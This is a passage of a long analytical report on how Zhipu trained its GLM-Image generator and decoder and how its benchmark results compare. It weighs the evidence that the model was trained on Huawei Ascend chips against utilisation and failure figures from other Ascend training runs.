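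Huawei also didn't say which stage of training the percentages come from. Pre-training can give each chip thousands of tokens at a time. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces pictures one token at a time for scoring, so each operator contains very little work and a slow host can leave the chips idle most of the time. Pipelining might help far more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, so the 20% could be typical of the whole run or apply to only a small part of it.

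## The published model: training stages, reused parts and test scores

Zhipu's English technical blog describes the stages of GLM-Image's training in order. Together with the model card, it gives a fairly good idea of the work the chips had to do.

### How Zhipu trained the generator

The generator predicts tokens, so Zhipu first had to turn every training picture into a sequence of them. A vision network describes each small square of the picture with a list of numbers. A tokenizer then compares the list with the entries in a fixed codebook, and the number of the closest entry becomes the token. Each square is 16 pixels wide and 16 pixels high, a 16-fold compression in each direction:

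*tokens = (width ÷ 16) × (height ÷ 16)*

Zhipu trained the generator on pictures 256 pixels wide, then on pictures of 512 pixels, and finally on a mix of sizes from 512 to 1,024. In an autoregressive model, attention compares each token with itself and with every earlier token. For square pictures, the numbers are:

| Stage | Width in pixels | Token grid | Tokens | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
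| First | 256 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 33,000 |
| Second | 512 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 525,000 |
| Third, largest size | 1,024 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 8.4 million |

Doubling a picture's width and height gives four times as many tokens and about 16 times as many pairs of tokens to compare. This is mainly a memory problem. A simple program stores the full square table of comparisons for every layer and attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side), at 2 bytes per entry. With 40 layers and 32 heads, which is typical for a model with 9 billion parameters, the tables for one picture take up 0.17 GB at 256 tokens, 2.7 GB at 1,024 and 43 GB at 4,096, or two thirds of the memory on a 64 GB chip. Fast attention kernels avoid the problem by working through the table in blocks and discarding each block after use. The other activations grow only in proportion to the number of tokens,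 but they are still 16 times as large in the third stage as in the first.

The amount of arithmetic grows much less. If the same model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, attention adds about 0.5% to the usual six operations per parameter per token in the first stage, and about 7.5% for the largest pictures in the third. Starting with small pictures therefore let Zhipu train the generator on about 16 times as many pictures with the same amount of computation.

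The type of token also affected how fast the generator learned. Older image tokens are designed to reconstruct a picture as exactly as possible. Zhipu chose semantic tokens, which according to The Decoder also carry information about what an area shows, such as a face, text or the background. Zhipu reported in its blog a training loss of about 3 with semantic tokens and about 7 with older tokens.

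If Zhipu used the standard formula, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 7 then means a typical probability of about 1 in 1,100, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20. Guessing uniformly at random from a hypothetical codebook of 16,384 entries would give a loss of 9.7.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee better pictures. A codebook with only one entry would give zero loss, but its tokens would contain no information. Semantic tokens are probably easier to predict partly because they leave out fine detail, which the decoder then has to supply. Still, the figures fit Zhipu's claim that the generator learns faster with semantic tokens, and faster learning means less chip time.

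Zhipu found that the generator became harder to control on large pictures if it produced all the tokens directly. Generators of this kind work row by row from the top left, as Zhou, He and colleagues explain in *FlashAR* (2026), a paper on speeding them up. The top of a poster is therefore fixed before the bottom is generated. Zhipu made the model start with the compact draft of about 256 tokens, so that every later token can draw on a complete layout. The draft lengthens the longest sequences by only 6%, but the shortest ones in the third stage by 25%.

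### How Zhipu trained the decoder

The finished pictures are 1,024 to 2,048 pixels wide, twice the width of those in the generator's third stage, but they have the same number of tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the output, and the decoder adds the detail that the tokens don't contain. To render text in a picture, the decoder also uses information from a glyph encoder about the shape of each character.

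The decoder doesn't handle pixels directly. Another network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses pictures into a smaller grid of numbers and turns the decoder's results back into pixels. Zhipu trained the decoder on these grids with a method called flow matching:

1. The software takes a number *x* from the compressed picture and a random number *e* as noise.
2. It picks a random *t* between 0 and 1 and calculates the mixture *(1 − t)x + te*.
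3. The decoder receives the mixture, *t* and the generator's tokens, and predicts *e − x*.
4. The loss is the square of the prediction's error.

If *x* is 2, *e* is −1 and *t* is 0.25, the mixture is 1.25 and the correct prediction is −3. Subtracting a quarter of −3 from 1.25 gives 2 again, so a correct prediction recovers the picture. Real predictions are imperfect, so the finished model removes the noise in 30 to 50 small steps. Training needs only one random *t* per picture. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on one picture takes about as much as three of those steps.

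### Post-training with separate rewards

After pre-training, Zhipu improved the two parts separately with reinforcement learning. For the generator it used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model produces several pictures for the same prompt and the software scores each one against the group:

*advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores*

If four pictures score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then makes the choices behind the last two pictures more likely and those behind the first two less likely. Some older methods train a second large network to estimate how good a result should be. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory.

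Flow matching normally produces the same picture every time from the same starting noise, so there would be no group of alternatives to compare. Zhipu therefore used flow-GRPO for the decoder, a version that adds some randomness during the denoising steps. *Refining Words in Pictures* lists the rewards:

| | Generator | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Method | GRPO | flow-GRPO |
| Content | A vision-language model judges the match with the prompt | LPIPS measures the similarity to a reference picture |
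| Text | A text-recognition model checks legibility | A text-recognition model checks legibility |
| Other | HPSv3 predicts how much people will like the picture | A special model checks whether hands look right |

Most of these rewards come from neural networks. These networks are not part of the published model, but their scores influenced its parameters. Zhipu has not disclosed what hardware it ran them on.

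### The load on the hardware

The first stage requires the fastest data loading. At 40% of peak speed, a server with eight 910B3 chips can train the generator on about 17,500 tokens per second, which is 68 small pictures per second in the first stage and four of the largest ones in the third. The host has to load and resize pictures at that rate, unless Zhipu converted them to tokens beforehand.

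In the third stage, long sequences fill the memory, and the mix of picture sizes makes the work uneven across chips. A 4,096-token picture requires at least four times as much computation as a 1,024-token picture, so chips with small pictures would have to wait for the others at the end of each step. Engineers usually prevent this by giving each chip a similar total number of tokens.

Reinforcement learning is different because the model has to produce new pictures before it can learn from them. LMSYS's *Full-Stack Performance Optimization of AR+DiT in SGL-Diffusion* (2026) includes measurements of GLM-Image on Ascend chips. LMSYS is a research organisation that helps develop SGLang, software for running models. Its measurements cover only the finished model, but the same calculations take place when a developer generates pictures for scoring:

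| Pictures at once | Generator, total | Generator, per picture | Decoder, total | Decoder, per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 s | 20.4 s | 12.2 s | 12.2 s |
| 8 | 25.9 s | 3.2 s | 112.2 s | 14.0 s |
| 32 | 33.2 s | 1.0 s | 420.6 s | 13.1 s |

The generator is much more efficient when it processes many pictures at once. For every new token, the chip reads all 18 GB of the generator's parameters from memory, which takes about 11 milliseconds on a 910B3. A picture of 1,024 tokens plus the draft therefore takes at least 14 seconds, however fast the cube cores are. With 32 pictures at once, a single read of the parameters produces a token for each picture. The decoder doesn't benefit in this way because a single picture already keeps the chip busy.

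Suppose Zhipu generated 16 pictures for each of 64 prompts and spread the work over 64 chips, 16 pictures on each. At LMSYS's speeds, the generator would take 29 seconds and the decoder 195 seconds, so most of the time spent producing examples to train the generator would go to running the decoder. Zhipu could have shortened this time by making smaller pictures or using fewer denoising steps.

### Parts that Zhipu reused

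The generator is based on GLM-4-9B-0414, a language model from April 2025. Zhipu added image tokens to its vocabulary, according to the *GLM-Image* model card. With a codebook of 16,384 entries and 4,096 numbers per entry in each table, the new input and output tables would contain about 134 million parameters, or 1.5% of the generator. Nearly all the other parameters would have started with their values from Zhipu's earlier language training.

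Zhipu has not disclosed which chips it used for that training. The language model came out three months after the US put Zhipu on the Entity List. The company could have trained it on Nvidia chips it already had, on Chinese chips or on both.

According to the licence section of the *GLM-Image* model card, the weights of the tokenizer and the vision network come from X-Omni, an image generator that a research team outside Zhipu published in 2025, and remain under X-Omni's Apache 2.0 licence. The card does not list the chips used to train them. Reusing weights is common practice and no reason to call the announcement dishonest, but it means that "full process" cannot mean Zhipu trained every parameter of the published model in this run.

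The decoder follows the design of CogView4, an earlier Zhipu image generator. The hardware used to train CogView4 would matter only if Zhipu had also copied its weights, which the model card doesn't indicate. The glyph encoder is based on Glyph-ByT5, which builds on ByT5, a language model from Google. Google usually trains its models on its own TPUs, so if Zhipu used the published Glyph-ByT5 weights, this small component was probably trained partly on American hardware.

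| Component | Origin | Evidence that Ascend chips trained it |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, starting weights | Zhipu's GLM-4-9B-0414 | None |
| Generator, image training | Zhipu, for GLM-Image | Direct statements by Zhipu and Huawei |
| Decoder, design | Zhipu's CogView4 | Not applicable |
| Decoder, weights | Zhipu, for GLM-Image | Indirect |
| Tokenizer and vision network | X-Omni | None |
| Glyph encoder | Glyph-ByT5 | None |
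| VAE | Not named on the model card | None |

### Did Zhipu train the decoder on Ascend?

The decoder matters most here because its training may have taken as much computation as the generator's. LMSYS measured 0.407 seconds per denoising step. Image generators often run the network twice in each step, once with the prompt and once without, to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. If LMSYS's figure includes both passes, training on one picture would take roughly 0.6 seconds. If it includes only one, training would take roughly 1.2 seconds. An eight-chip server would then need three to six months to train the decoder on the smaller of the two hypothetical datasets, which has 100 million pictures, compared with about two months for the generator. The decoder estimate is rough because it is based on one picture size and on software for running the model rather than training it.

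The companies' detailed claim covers only the model's "autoregressive structure", which taken literally excludes the decoder. But the opening paragraph of the MindSpore post describes all of GLM-Image as a discrete autoregressive image generation model, so the writer may have used "autoregressive" to mean the complete model.

The post recommends the fused AdamW and EMA operator for diffusion training. Zhipu may have used it to train the decoder, the only diffusion model in GLM-Image, but the post doesn't confirm this. Huawei wrote that it had used pipelined dispatch to solve a problem, but about the operator it wrote only that CANN's library provides it and that it reduces swings in the loss of diffusion models. MindSpeed's documentation also marks the operator as unsupported with MindSpore, which is another reason not to assume that Zhipu used it.

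Reinforcement learning gives a better reason to think the decoder was trained on Ascend. The generator's rewards come from models that score pictures, but the generator produces only tokens, which have to be decoded into pictures first. The MindSpore post implies that Zhipu's reinforcement learning ran on Ascend. If that includes generating and scoring the pictures, the decoder very likely ran there too, at least for the forward pass. Training it there would then have been a smaller step, though not a trivial one, because the backward pass needs its own operators.

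Zhipu probably trained the decoder on Ascend, given this argument and the general claims in the headlines, but the companies have not stated this directly in anything they published.

### Zhipu's own test results

Zhipu based its "state of the art" claim mainly on CVTG-2K, a test of text inside pictures. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes it as 2,000 prompts that each require two to five separate pieces of English text. The main measure is the share of words that the model renders correctly. The survey found that reported scores for leading models mostly fall between 0.83 and 0.87. GLM-Image scored 0.9116, which is above that range.

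These are GLM-Image's positions among all the models, open and closed, with a score in the *GLM-Image* model card:

| Test | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|
| CVTG-2K, word accuracy | 0.9116 | 1st of 9 |
| CVTG-2K, CLIPScore (match between picture and prompt) | 0.7877 | 7th of 9 |
| LongText-Bench, Chinese | 0.979 | 2nd of 9 |
| LongText-Bench, English | 0.952 | 5th of 9 |
| OneIG-Bench, English | 0.528 | Joint 8th of 14 |
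| OneIG-Bench, Chinese | 0.511 | 7th of 11 |
| TIIF-Bench, short prompts | 81.01 | 7th of 16 |
| TIIF-Bench, long prompts | 81.02 | 8th of 16 |
| DPG-Bench | 84.78 | 9th of 14 |

LongText-Bench tests longer passages of text. Among the open models, GLM-Image scored highest in Chinese and on the average of Chinese and English, but Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 did slightly better in English. The last three tests cover a wider range of pictures and emphasize following the prompt. GLM-Image ranks in the middle on all three, above several much older models such as Stable Diffusion XL.

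Even the strong CVTG-2K result is poor evidence of what Ascend training contributed. According to the model card, the glyph encoder significantly improves text accuracy, and there is no evidence that this component was trained on Ascend chips.

### Independent tests in 2026

Outside tests confirm that GLM-Image renders text well, but they also show that it follows prompts less closely than most of the models tested. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and model settings with 4,000 prompts, half in Chinese and half in English. GLM-Image was first or joint first among the open models on all five measures of text quality. Its character accuracy was 0.78, just behind the closed model Seedream 4.5 at 0.79. But it came last of the 18 on a checklist of details from the prompt, with 86% correct, and second from last when a fine-tuned model judged how well the picture matched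 the prompt overall.

Most of the researchers work at Tencent, which makes a competing model, HunyuanImage, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate GLM-Image's lead in text. That makes the finding quite convincing. The comparison with closed models is less certain, because those models often rewrite the user's prompt and add words that the strict text measures count as mistakes.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) were even more negative about GLM-Image in *Qwen-Image-Bench*. They asked each of 18 models for 1,000 pictures, in both languages, and scored them with a judge model trained on more than 130,000 human-labelled examples. With Chinese prompts, GLM-Image came last with 48.19 points out of 100, against 64.69 for the winner, OpenAI's GPT Image 2. It was only 0.07 points behind the next model, so its exact rank means little. Professional reviewers also put GLM-Image last, giving it an average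 of 2.40 out of 10, against 9.10 for GPT Image 2.

Li and colleagues work at Alibaba, another competitor, but their ranking doesn't look designed to flatter the company. Their reviewers gave Alibaba's first Qwen-Image the second-lowest score, 2.70, and the company's newest model placed fifth overall. The benchmark also focuses on professional creative work, where visual appeal and realism matter more than in Zhipu's text tests.

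Zhou and colleagues report that GLM-Image scored 70.34 on GenEval, a simpler test of whether the right objects appear in the right colours, numbers and positions. The model placed objects correctly in 65% of cases and drew the right number of them in 45%. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that recent models score about 90 on the same test.

Other developers have since repeated the CVTG-2K test. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a November report on a newer model, lists GLM-Image at 0.886 instead of Zhipu's 0.9116, which means 114 mistakes per 1,000 words instead of 88. Different settings could explain the gap, because GLM-Image chooses its tokens partly at random and Zhipu strongly recommends having its language model GLM-4.7 rewrite the prompt first. GLM-Image was still well ahead of the original Qwen-Image, which scored 0.834 in the same table.

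GLM-Image soon lost its claimed first place among open models. In May 2026, *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reported a word accuracy of 0.9128 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The lead over Zhipu's figure is about one word in 800, far too small to show that HiDream is better at text. In the test by Liang and colleagues, GLM-Image was clearly ahead, with a character accuracy of 0.78 against HiDream's 0.57.

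By late 2026, GLM-Image was still a useful open model for posters and diagrams, but the best image generators were much better. In October, Hu and colleagues tested more than 20 systems, but not GLM-Image, on 801 very hard prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro had the best result for a dedicated image model, meeting every requirement in 23.9% of the tasks it was scored on. Seedream 4.5, which had beaten GLM-Image on most of the tests in Zhipu's own tables, scored 3.0%.

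### Why the scores are weak evidence about the chips

Given the same program and data, any chip that calculates correctly produces nearly the same model. A chip that is half as fast takes twice as long, but the test scores don't change. Good pictures therefore show that the system worked well enough to finish training, but not how efficiently it did so.

The poor scores are just as hard to interpret, because the published results can't show what caused them. GLM-Image may follow prompts poorly because of its data, its choice of tokens or its modest size. Ascend could also have contributed, for example if faulty operators damaged the training or slow software left Zhipu less time for experiments.

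To compare Ascend with Nvidia, Zhipu would have to train the same model on Nvidia chips, with the same data in the same order and the same settings. If the two training losses stayed close throughout, Ascend's calculations would be accurate enough for this work. Zhipu could then compare the systems' efficiency by training time, energy use and number of interruptions. Training a smaller model on both systems for a few days would also be informative and would cost much less.

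Speed comparisons of the finished model can also mislead unless the software and settings match. Zhou and colleagues measured about 110 seconds per picture on an Nvidia H20, a chip with reduced computing power that Nvidia designed for China. LMSYS measured 155 seconds on one Ascend chip, about 40% longer. After LMSYS engineers replaced the software that runs the generator, the same chip took 78 seconds, almost 30% less time than the H20. The two teams may also have used different picture sizes and numbers of denoising steps, and the H20 time may cover only the generator.

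## Other teams' training runs on Ascend chips

Zhipu has not disclosed how many chips it used to train GLM-Image or how efficiently they ran. Other organisations have published both figures for their own Ascend runs, and one of them used MindSpore on machines from the same series as Zhipu's. Their results give a realistic range for Zhipu's utilisation. Earlier Ascend models also help test Zhipu's claim to be first.

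### Was GLM-Image the first?

Other teams had trained multimodal models on Ascend chips with MindSpore before GLM-Image. In 2021, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented Zidong Taichu, which handles text, images and speech. In December 2023, Huawei researchers described PanGu-Draw, a diffusion model with 5 billion parameters that generates images, as GLM-Image does. MindVL, which interprets images rather than generating them, came out in 2025, four months before GLM-Image. Its developers also used Ascend chips, but trained it with MindSpeed-MLLM, another Huawei package, instead of MindSpore.

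Zhipu's claim therefore depends on the words "state of the art", which exclude any model that did not lead on some test when it came out. GLM-Image led in text accuracy, and only among open models. PanGu-Draw came out before CVTG-2K, the main test Zhipu relied on, so it could not have led on that test at release. A developer who can choose both the test and the competitors can nearly always find a test on which its model leads, so excluding the earlier models on this basis does not show that they were worse for their time.

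The wider claim, without the word "multimodal", is wrong by Huawei's own account. Nine months before GLM-Image came out, Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reported that a language model trained on Ascend chips advanced the state of the art among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Huawei used different software for that model, so the wider claim could be true only if it were limited to MindSpore.

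### China Telecom's TeleChat2

The closest published match to Zhipu's setup is TeleChat2, a language model with 115 billion parameters from the state-owned operator China Telecom. The company had trained an earlier TeleChat on 640 Nvidia A100 chips. For the new series it moved to MindSpore and a cluster of Atlas 900 A2 machines with up to about 8,000 Ascend chips. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* lists the utilisation the team reached in four configurations:

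| Chips | Tokens per sequence | Tokens per step | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8,000 | 1 million | 36.3% |
| 4,096 | 8,000 | 4 million | 33.8% |
| 6,144 | 8,000 | 6 million | 34.1% |
| 4,096 | 128,000 | 4 million | 34.5% |

With 12 times as many chips, the system did about 11.3 times as much useful work per second. The engineers kept the loss this small partly by changing the schedule for each cluster size. These figures suggest that the network between A2 servers need not be a serious obstacle, even for a model far larger than GLM-Image.

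Zhipu's utilisation could still have been lower. The TeleChat2 team used MindSpore's own optimiser sharding, which requires static graph mode. Huawei's account of GLM-Image instead describes dynamic mode, which puts more work on the host. There is no published figure for MindSpore's utilisation in dynamic mode.

China Telecom also reported 184 hardware failures during pre-training, a count that teams rarely publish. Optical modules, which connect the network cables, caused 36 and the accelerators' memory caused 33, while the categories for AI cores and whole NPUs account for only eight. By the later stages, the core hardware averaged four days between failures, and the longest uninterrupted stretch of training was 12 days (288 hours).

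The team was less satisfied with the failure-handling tools. Engineers struggled to interpret error codes and find the machine that had caused a problem, which lengthened each interruption. A customer without China Telecom's staff, or support from the Huawei engineers whom the team thanks in its report, would probably have lost more time.

### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei itself has the highest reported utilisation for a large Ascend run. Its Pangu team trained Pangu Ultra, a dense language model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 chips. The Pangu Ultra paper doesn't name the chip model, but it describes servers with eight chips, 64 GB of memory per chip and 200-gigabit links between servers, which fits the 910B.

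Utilisation rose from about 43% to above 52%. This is a gain of nine percentage points, or about 21% more work from the same chips, though the paper calls it a 9% relative improvement. By the usual rule of thumb, the run required about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the chips were 910B3s, the run would have taken about 119 days at 43% utilisation and 98 days at 52%.

Even the 43% required a lot of tuning, mainly to shorten the time chips spent waiting in the pipeline. In pipeline parallelism, the first chip starts while the others have nothing to do, and at the end the last chip finishes alone. With *p* stages and *n* portions of data, the share of time lost is

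*idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)*

Pangu Ultra was split into 8 pipeline stages. Each training step divided 2,048 sequences among 128 copies of the model, so each copy's pipeline received 16. The chips were therefore idle for 7 ÷ (7 + 16), or about 30%, of the time. The engineers then gave each chip six small groups of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large block. This made each wait a sixth as long and cut the idle share to 7 ÷ (7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%, but data had to pass between chips more often.

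They gained most of the remaining nine points by fusing operators and overlapping communication with computation. One of the techniques was MC², which is related to the COC feature that Huawei mentioned for GLM-Image. They used MindSpeed and Megatron, Nvidia's open-source training package, so the 52% doesn't show what MindSpore can do.

The training loss never spiked, which the Pangu team attributes to changes in the model's design. They tested this by training a 13-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens with and without the main change, and the version without it had clear spikes. Since both versions ran on Ascend, the smooth curve is evidence for the design and doesn't show that Ascend is more stable than other hardware.

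Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. This reduces computation, but the chips have to exchange tokens constantly, and chips with frequently used experts get more work than the rest. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0% utilisation for a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 chips, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips before tuning. Throughput per chip rose from about 153 to 243 tokens per second.

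Part of that efficiency came from designing the model around the hardware. The team simulated roughly 10,000 possible designs on the 910B and chose one with 61 layers, which trained almost 15% faster in simulation than an otherwise identical one with 66. In *Pangu Pro MoE*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) grouped the experts of a smaller model to spread the work more evenly across chips. Zhipu had less freedom to design around the hardware because GLM-Image's generator took its basic shape from an existing language model.

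### Slow hosts in larger runs

Two later China Telecom reports support Huawei's account of the host as a bottleneck. Both describe CPU work that left the accelerators waiting.

Liu and colleagues, who trained models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, found that monitoring programs and other processes were taking CPU time from the training program. They reserved some CPU cores for training and moved everything else to the rest. This raised throughput by 1% to 2% in small tests and by 10% to 15% in large clusters. Changing how the servers managed memory access for connected devices added another 3% to 5% on 4,096 chips.

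*TeleChat to Xing4* reports the same pattern for China Telecom's next series, Xing 4, where similar changes brought gains of 1% to 2% on 512 Ascend 910C accelerators and 5% to 10% on 8,192. Larger clusters gain more because each step waits for the slowest host, and with more hosts, at least one is more likely to be late. Huawei's 20% gain from pipelined dispatch is therefore plausible for a large cluster. It is also plausible for a small one, because pipelining speeds up the normal work of every host.

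Before Liu and colleagues automated the search, their engineers needed about seven days to decide how to divide a 438-billion-parameter model among the chips. A program that estimated memory use and speed in advance cut this to half a day. The setup it found took 39.97 seconds per step on 4,096 chips, slightly less than the 40.08 seconds for the best manual setup.

Neither report includes a utilisation figure, but the Xing 4 team published step times for its 285-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips, with sequences of 262,144 tokens. Abandoning pipeline parallelism and removing duplicate work in the optimiser cut the step time from 36.4 seconds to 28.9, and a change to the backward pass then cut it to 24.5. The team also released a 29-billion-parameter Xing 4 model, which it says it trained entirely on Ascend with MindSpore.

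### DeepSeek's failed run and a later success

The strongest evidence against Ascend is an August 2025 Financial Times report about DeepSeek. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Ascend chips after encouragement from the Chinese authorities. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

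DeepSeek's experience is consistent with the Pangu results. Huawei had already completed its 8,192-chip run by then, but its own engineers ran it with a model Huawei had designed for the hardware, whereas DeepSeek was trying to bring its own methods to a new platform. The speech and language company iFlytek did train its models on Ascend, but it has also described losing efficiency and development time in the move from Nvidia. Both cases suggest that the result depended heavily on how much engineering work the customer and Huawei could put in.

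Less than a year later, a group that included Huawei announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, updating all its parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* traces the claim to the Shenzhen city government, as reported by the South China Morning Post. OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China's AI self-reliance* presents this as a step from inference, where Chinese chips had done well, towards training, where they had struggled.

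However, this run was only post-training, and the group started from DeepSeek's finished model. The 1,000 chips were also newer than those in Zhipu's server. The announcement shows that Ascend could run the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimiser on a very large and complicated model, but not that DeepSeek could now pre-train such a model on Ascend.

A technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), almost certainly describes the same project. The team reached 11.67% utilisation on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the publicly available setup and 34.22% after extensive changes. The lower figure is probably the best available indication of the utilisation a customer would get from public Ascend software on a new and unusual model.

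According to the report, communication took up 52% of the total running time of the operations on the chips. One cause was that each processor had 64 GB of memory, which forced the team to split single layers among four processors. Later changes allowed the team to split the attention layers between only two processors, which reduced communication.

The rest was mostly a software problem. One training step contained 206,503 calculations on the profiled processors. More than half of them took less than 20 microseconds, and many only copied numbers or changed their format. The team merged chains of such operations and rewrote slow ones. Its new version of one routine normalisation step ran 11.9 times as fast as the old one, and a fused version of another common function ran 8.9 times as fast. Speedups that large in such basic operations mean that nobody had optimised them properly for this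 model.

The institute's evidence on stability comes from a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On 128 processors, the team completed 800 training steps without an invalid result or a skipped step. Each step contained 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, so the run covered at most 839 million tokens. Pangu Ultra's pre-training covered almost 16,000 times as many tokens.

The institute describes 16 "NPUs" per server, each with 64 GB of memory, half that of a complete 910C. It therefore seems to count the chip's two dies separately, so 128 NPUs would be only 64 complete chips.

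Other Chinese developers, including the delivery company Meituan and the start-up ModelBest, also presented models trained on domestic chips in 2026. "Domestic" can mean chips from Huawei, Cambricon or another Chinese maker, so these models are evidence about Ascend only if their developers name the chip. *ForgeTrain* (2026) reports training runs on Ascend for two much smaller language models, with 130 million and 1 billion parameters, using AI-written training software.

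### Comparing the utilisation figures

| Run | Chips | Utilisation before and after tuning | Huawei's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 8,192, probably 910B | 43% to 52% | Trained the model |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000, probably 910B | 18.9% to 30.0% | Trained the model |
| TeleChat2 | 512 to 6,144, A2 series | 33.8% to 36.3% after tuning | Supplied engineering support |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training | At least 1,000 910C | 11.7% to 34.2% | Belonged to the group |

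Huawei was involved in all four runs, and the teams measured their own results. The figures are therefore better evidence of what Ascend can do with the manufacturer's help than of what an ordinary customer should expect. They are a reasonable guide to Zhipu's run because Zhipu also had Huawei's help. Utilisation of about 30% to 36% in that run would be consistent with most of the figures, but none of the four models generates images, and a diffusion decoder could behave quite differently.

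The percentages are similar to some reported for Nvidia chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, recommends aiming for more than 40%. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports about 50% for medium-sized models in a Romanian language model family and 41.8% at 6 billion parameters. Those runs used only four H100 chips, so they avoided most of the communication problems of a large cluster. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's much newer B300.

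But equal percentages don't mean equal speed, because the chips' peak rates differ:

| Chip | Peak 16-bit rate | Utilisation | Useful work per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B3, at TeleChat2's rate | 295 TFLOPS | 34.1% | 101 TFLOPS |
| Nvidia H100, *Neurograf v1* | 990 TFLOPS | 41.8% | 414 TFLOPS |
| Nvidia B300, *Beam Model Technical Report* | 2,250 TFLOPS | 21% | 473 TFLOPS |

On these figures, a developer would need four or five 910B3 chips to match one of the Nvidia chips, even though the B300 has the lowest utilisation in the table. The comparison is rough because the models and cluster sizes differ.

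Teams also count operations differently. The Beam team left out the core attention calculations, which made up about 2% of its total. These calculations made up 26.5% of the total in ForgeTrain's 130-million-parameter model, so leaving them out would have made utilisation look much too low. Utilisation also depends on the assumed peak speed. A 910B3 that does 100 TFLOPS of useful work has a utilisation of 34% if the peak is 295 TFLOPS, but 32% if the peak includes the vector cores.

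### How long a run like Zhipu's might take

The measured figures allow a rough calculation of training time. The inputs below are invented, apart from the size of GLM-Image's generator. Suppose Zhipu trained its 9 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens with 1,000 Ascend 910B3 chips. The work comes to

*6 × 9 billion × 1 trillion = 5.4 × 10²² operations*

At 34% utilisation, each chip does about 100 trillion useful operations per second, so 1,000 chips do about 10¹⁷. The run would take around 540,000 seconds, or 6.2 days. At the other utilisation figures reported for Ascend, it would take:

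| Utilisation | Reported for | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 11.7% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, before tuning | 18.1 |
| 18.9% | Pangu Ultra MoE, before tuning | 11.2 |
| 30.0% | Pangu Ultra MoE, after tuning | 7.1 |
| 36.3% | TeleChat2, 512 chips | 5.8 |
| 52% | Pangu Ultra, after tuning | 4.1 |

The other unknowns make a much bigger difference. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as they were in the 6.2-day example:

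| Input | Lower value | Time | Higher value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.1 trillion | 15 hours | 8 trillion | 50 days |
| Chips | 64 | 97 days | 8,192 | 18 hours |
| Peak rate per chip | 280 TFLOPS | 6.6 days | 400 TFLOPS | 4.6 days |

The two token counts correspond to the hypothetical datasets used earlier. Switching from one to the other changes the result by a factor of 80, while the full range of reported utilisation changes it by a factor of about 4.5. Even if Zhipu published its exact utilisation, readers could infer little about the size of the run without the number of chips or tokens.

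The release dates set a loose lower limit on the number of chips. The language model behind the generator came out nine months before GLM-Image. If image training began after that and ran at 34% utilisation, 1 trillion tokens would have required at least 23 chips, or three servers, and 8 trillion at least about 180 chips, or 23 servers. Zhipu could have started earlier with an internal version, and these numbers leave out failed experiments, reinforcement learning and the decoder. On the earlier estimates, the decoder would add 1.5 to 3 times the generator's chip time for the same pictures.

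A run of this size would be a weak test of the hardware's reliability. China Telecom's cluster of several thousand chips averaged four days between failures. If failures are proportional to the number of chips, a similar cluster of 1,000 would fail about once every 16 to 32 days, so a six-day run would probably finish without a hardware failure.

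## What Zhipu ran on Chinese chips after January 2026

On 11 February 2026, four weeks after GLM-Image, Zhipu released GLM-5, its flagship language model. *GLM-5* (Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, 2026), the technical report, states that the model has 744 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion operations, or about 6.8 × 10²⁴. That is roughly 16 times what GLM-Image's generator would have needed with the larger of the two hypothetical datasets.

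A run of that size almost certainly began before GLM-Image came out, so Zhipu probably chose the hardware before it had the full results of its Ascend run. The models it released later in 2026 are better evidence of what it concluded from the Ascend run.

### How the false reports about GLM-5 arose

On the day Zhipu released GLM-5, Reuters reported, citing the company's statement, that the model "was developed using domestically manufactured chips for inference". The report named Huawei's Ascend and products from Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. The wording is awkward because inference normally comes after a model's development. Without "for inference", the sentence becomes a claim that Zhipu developed GLM-5 on Chinese chips.

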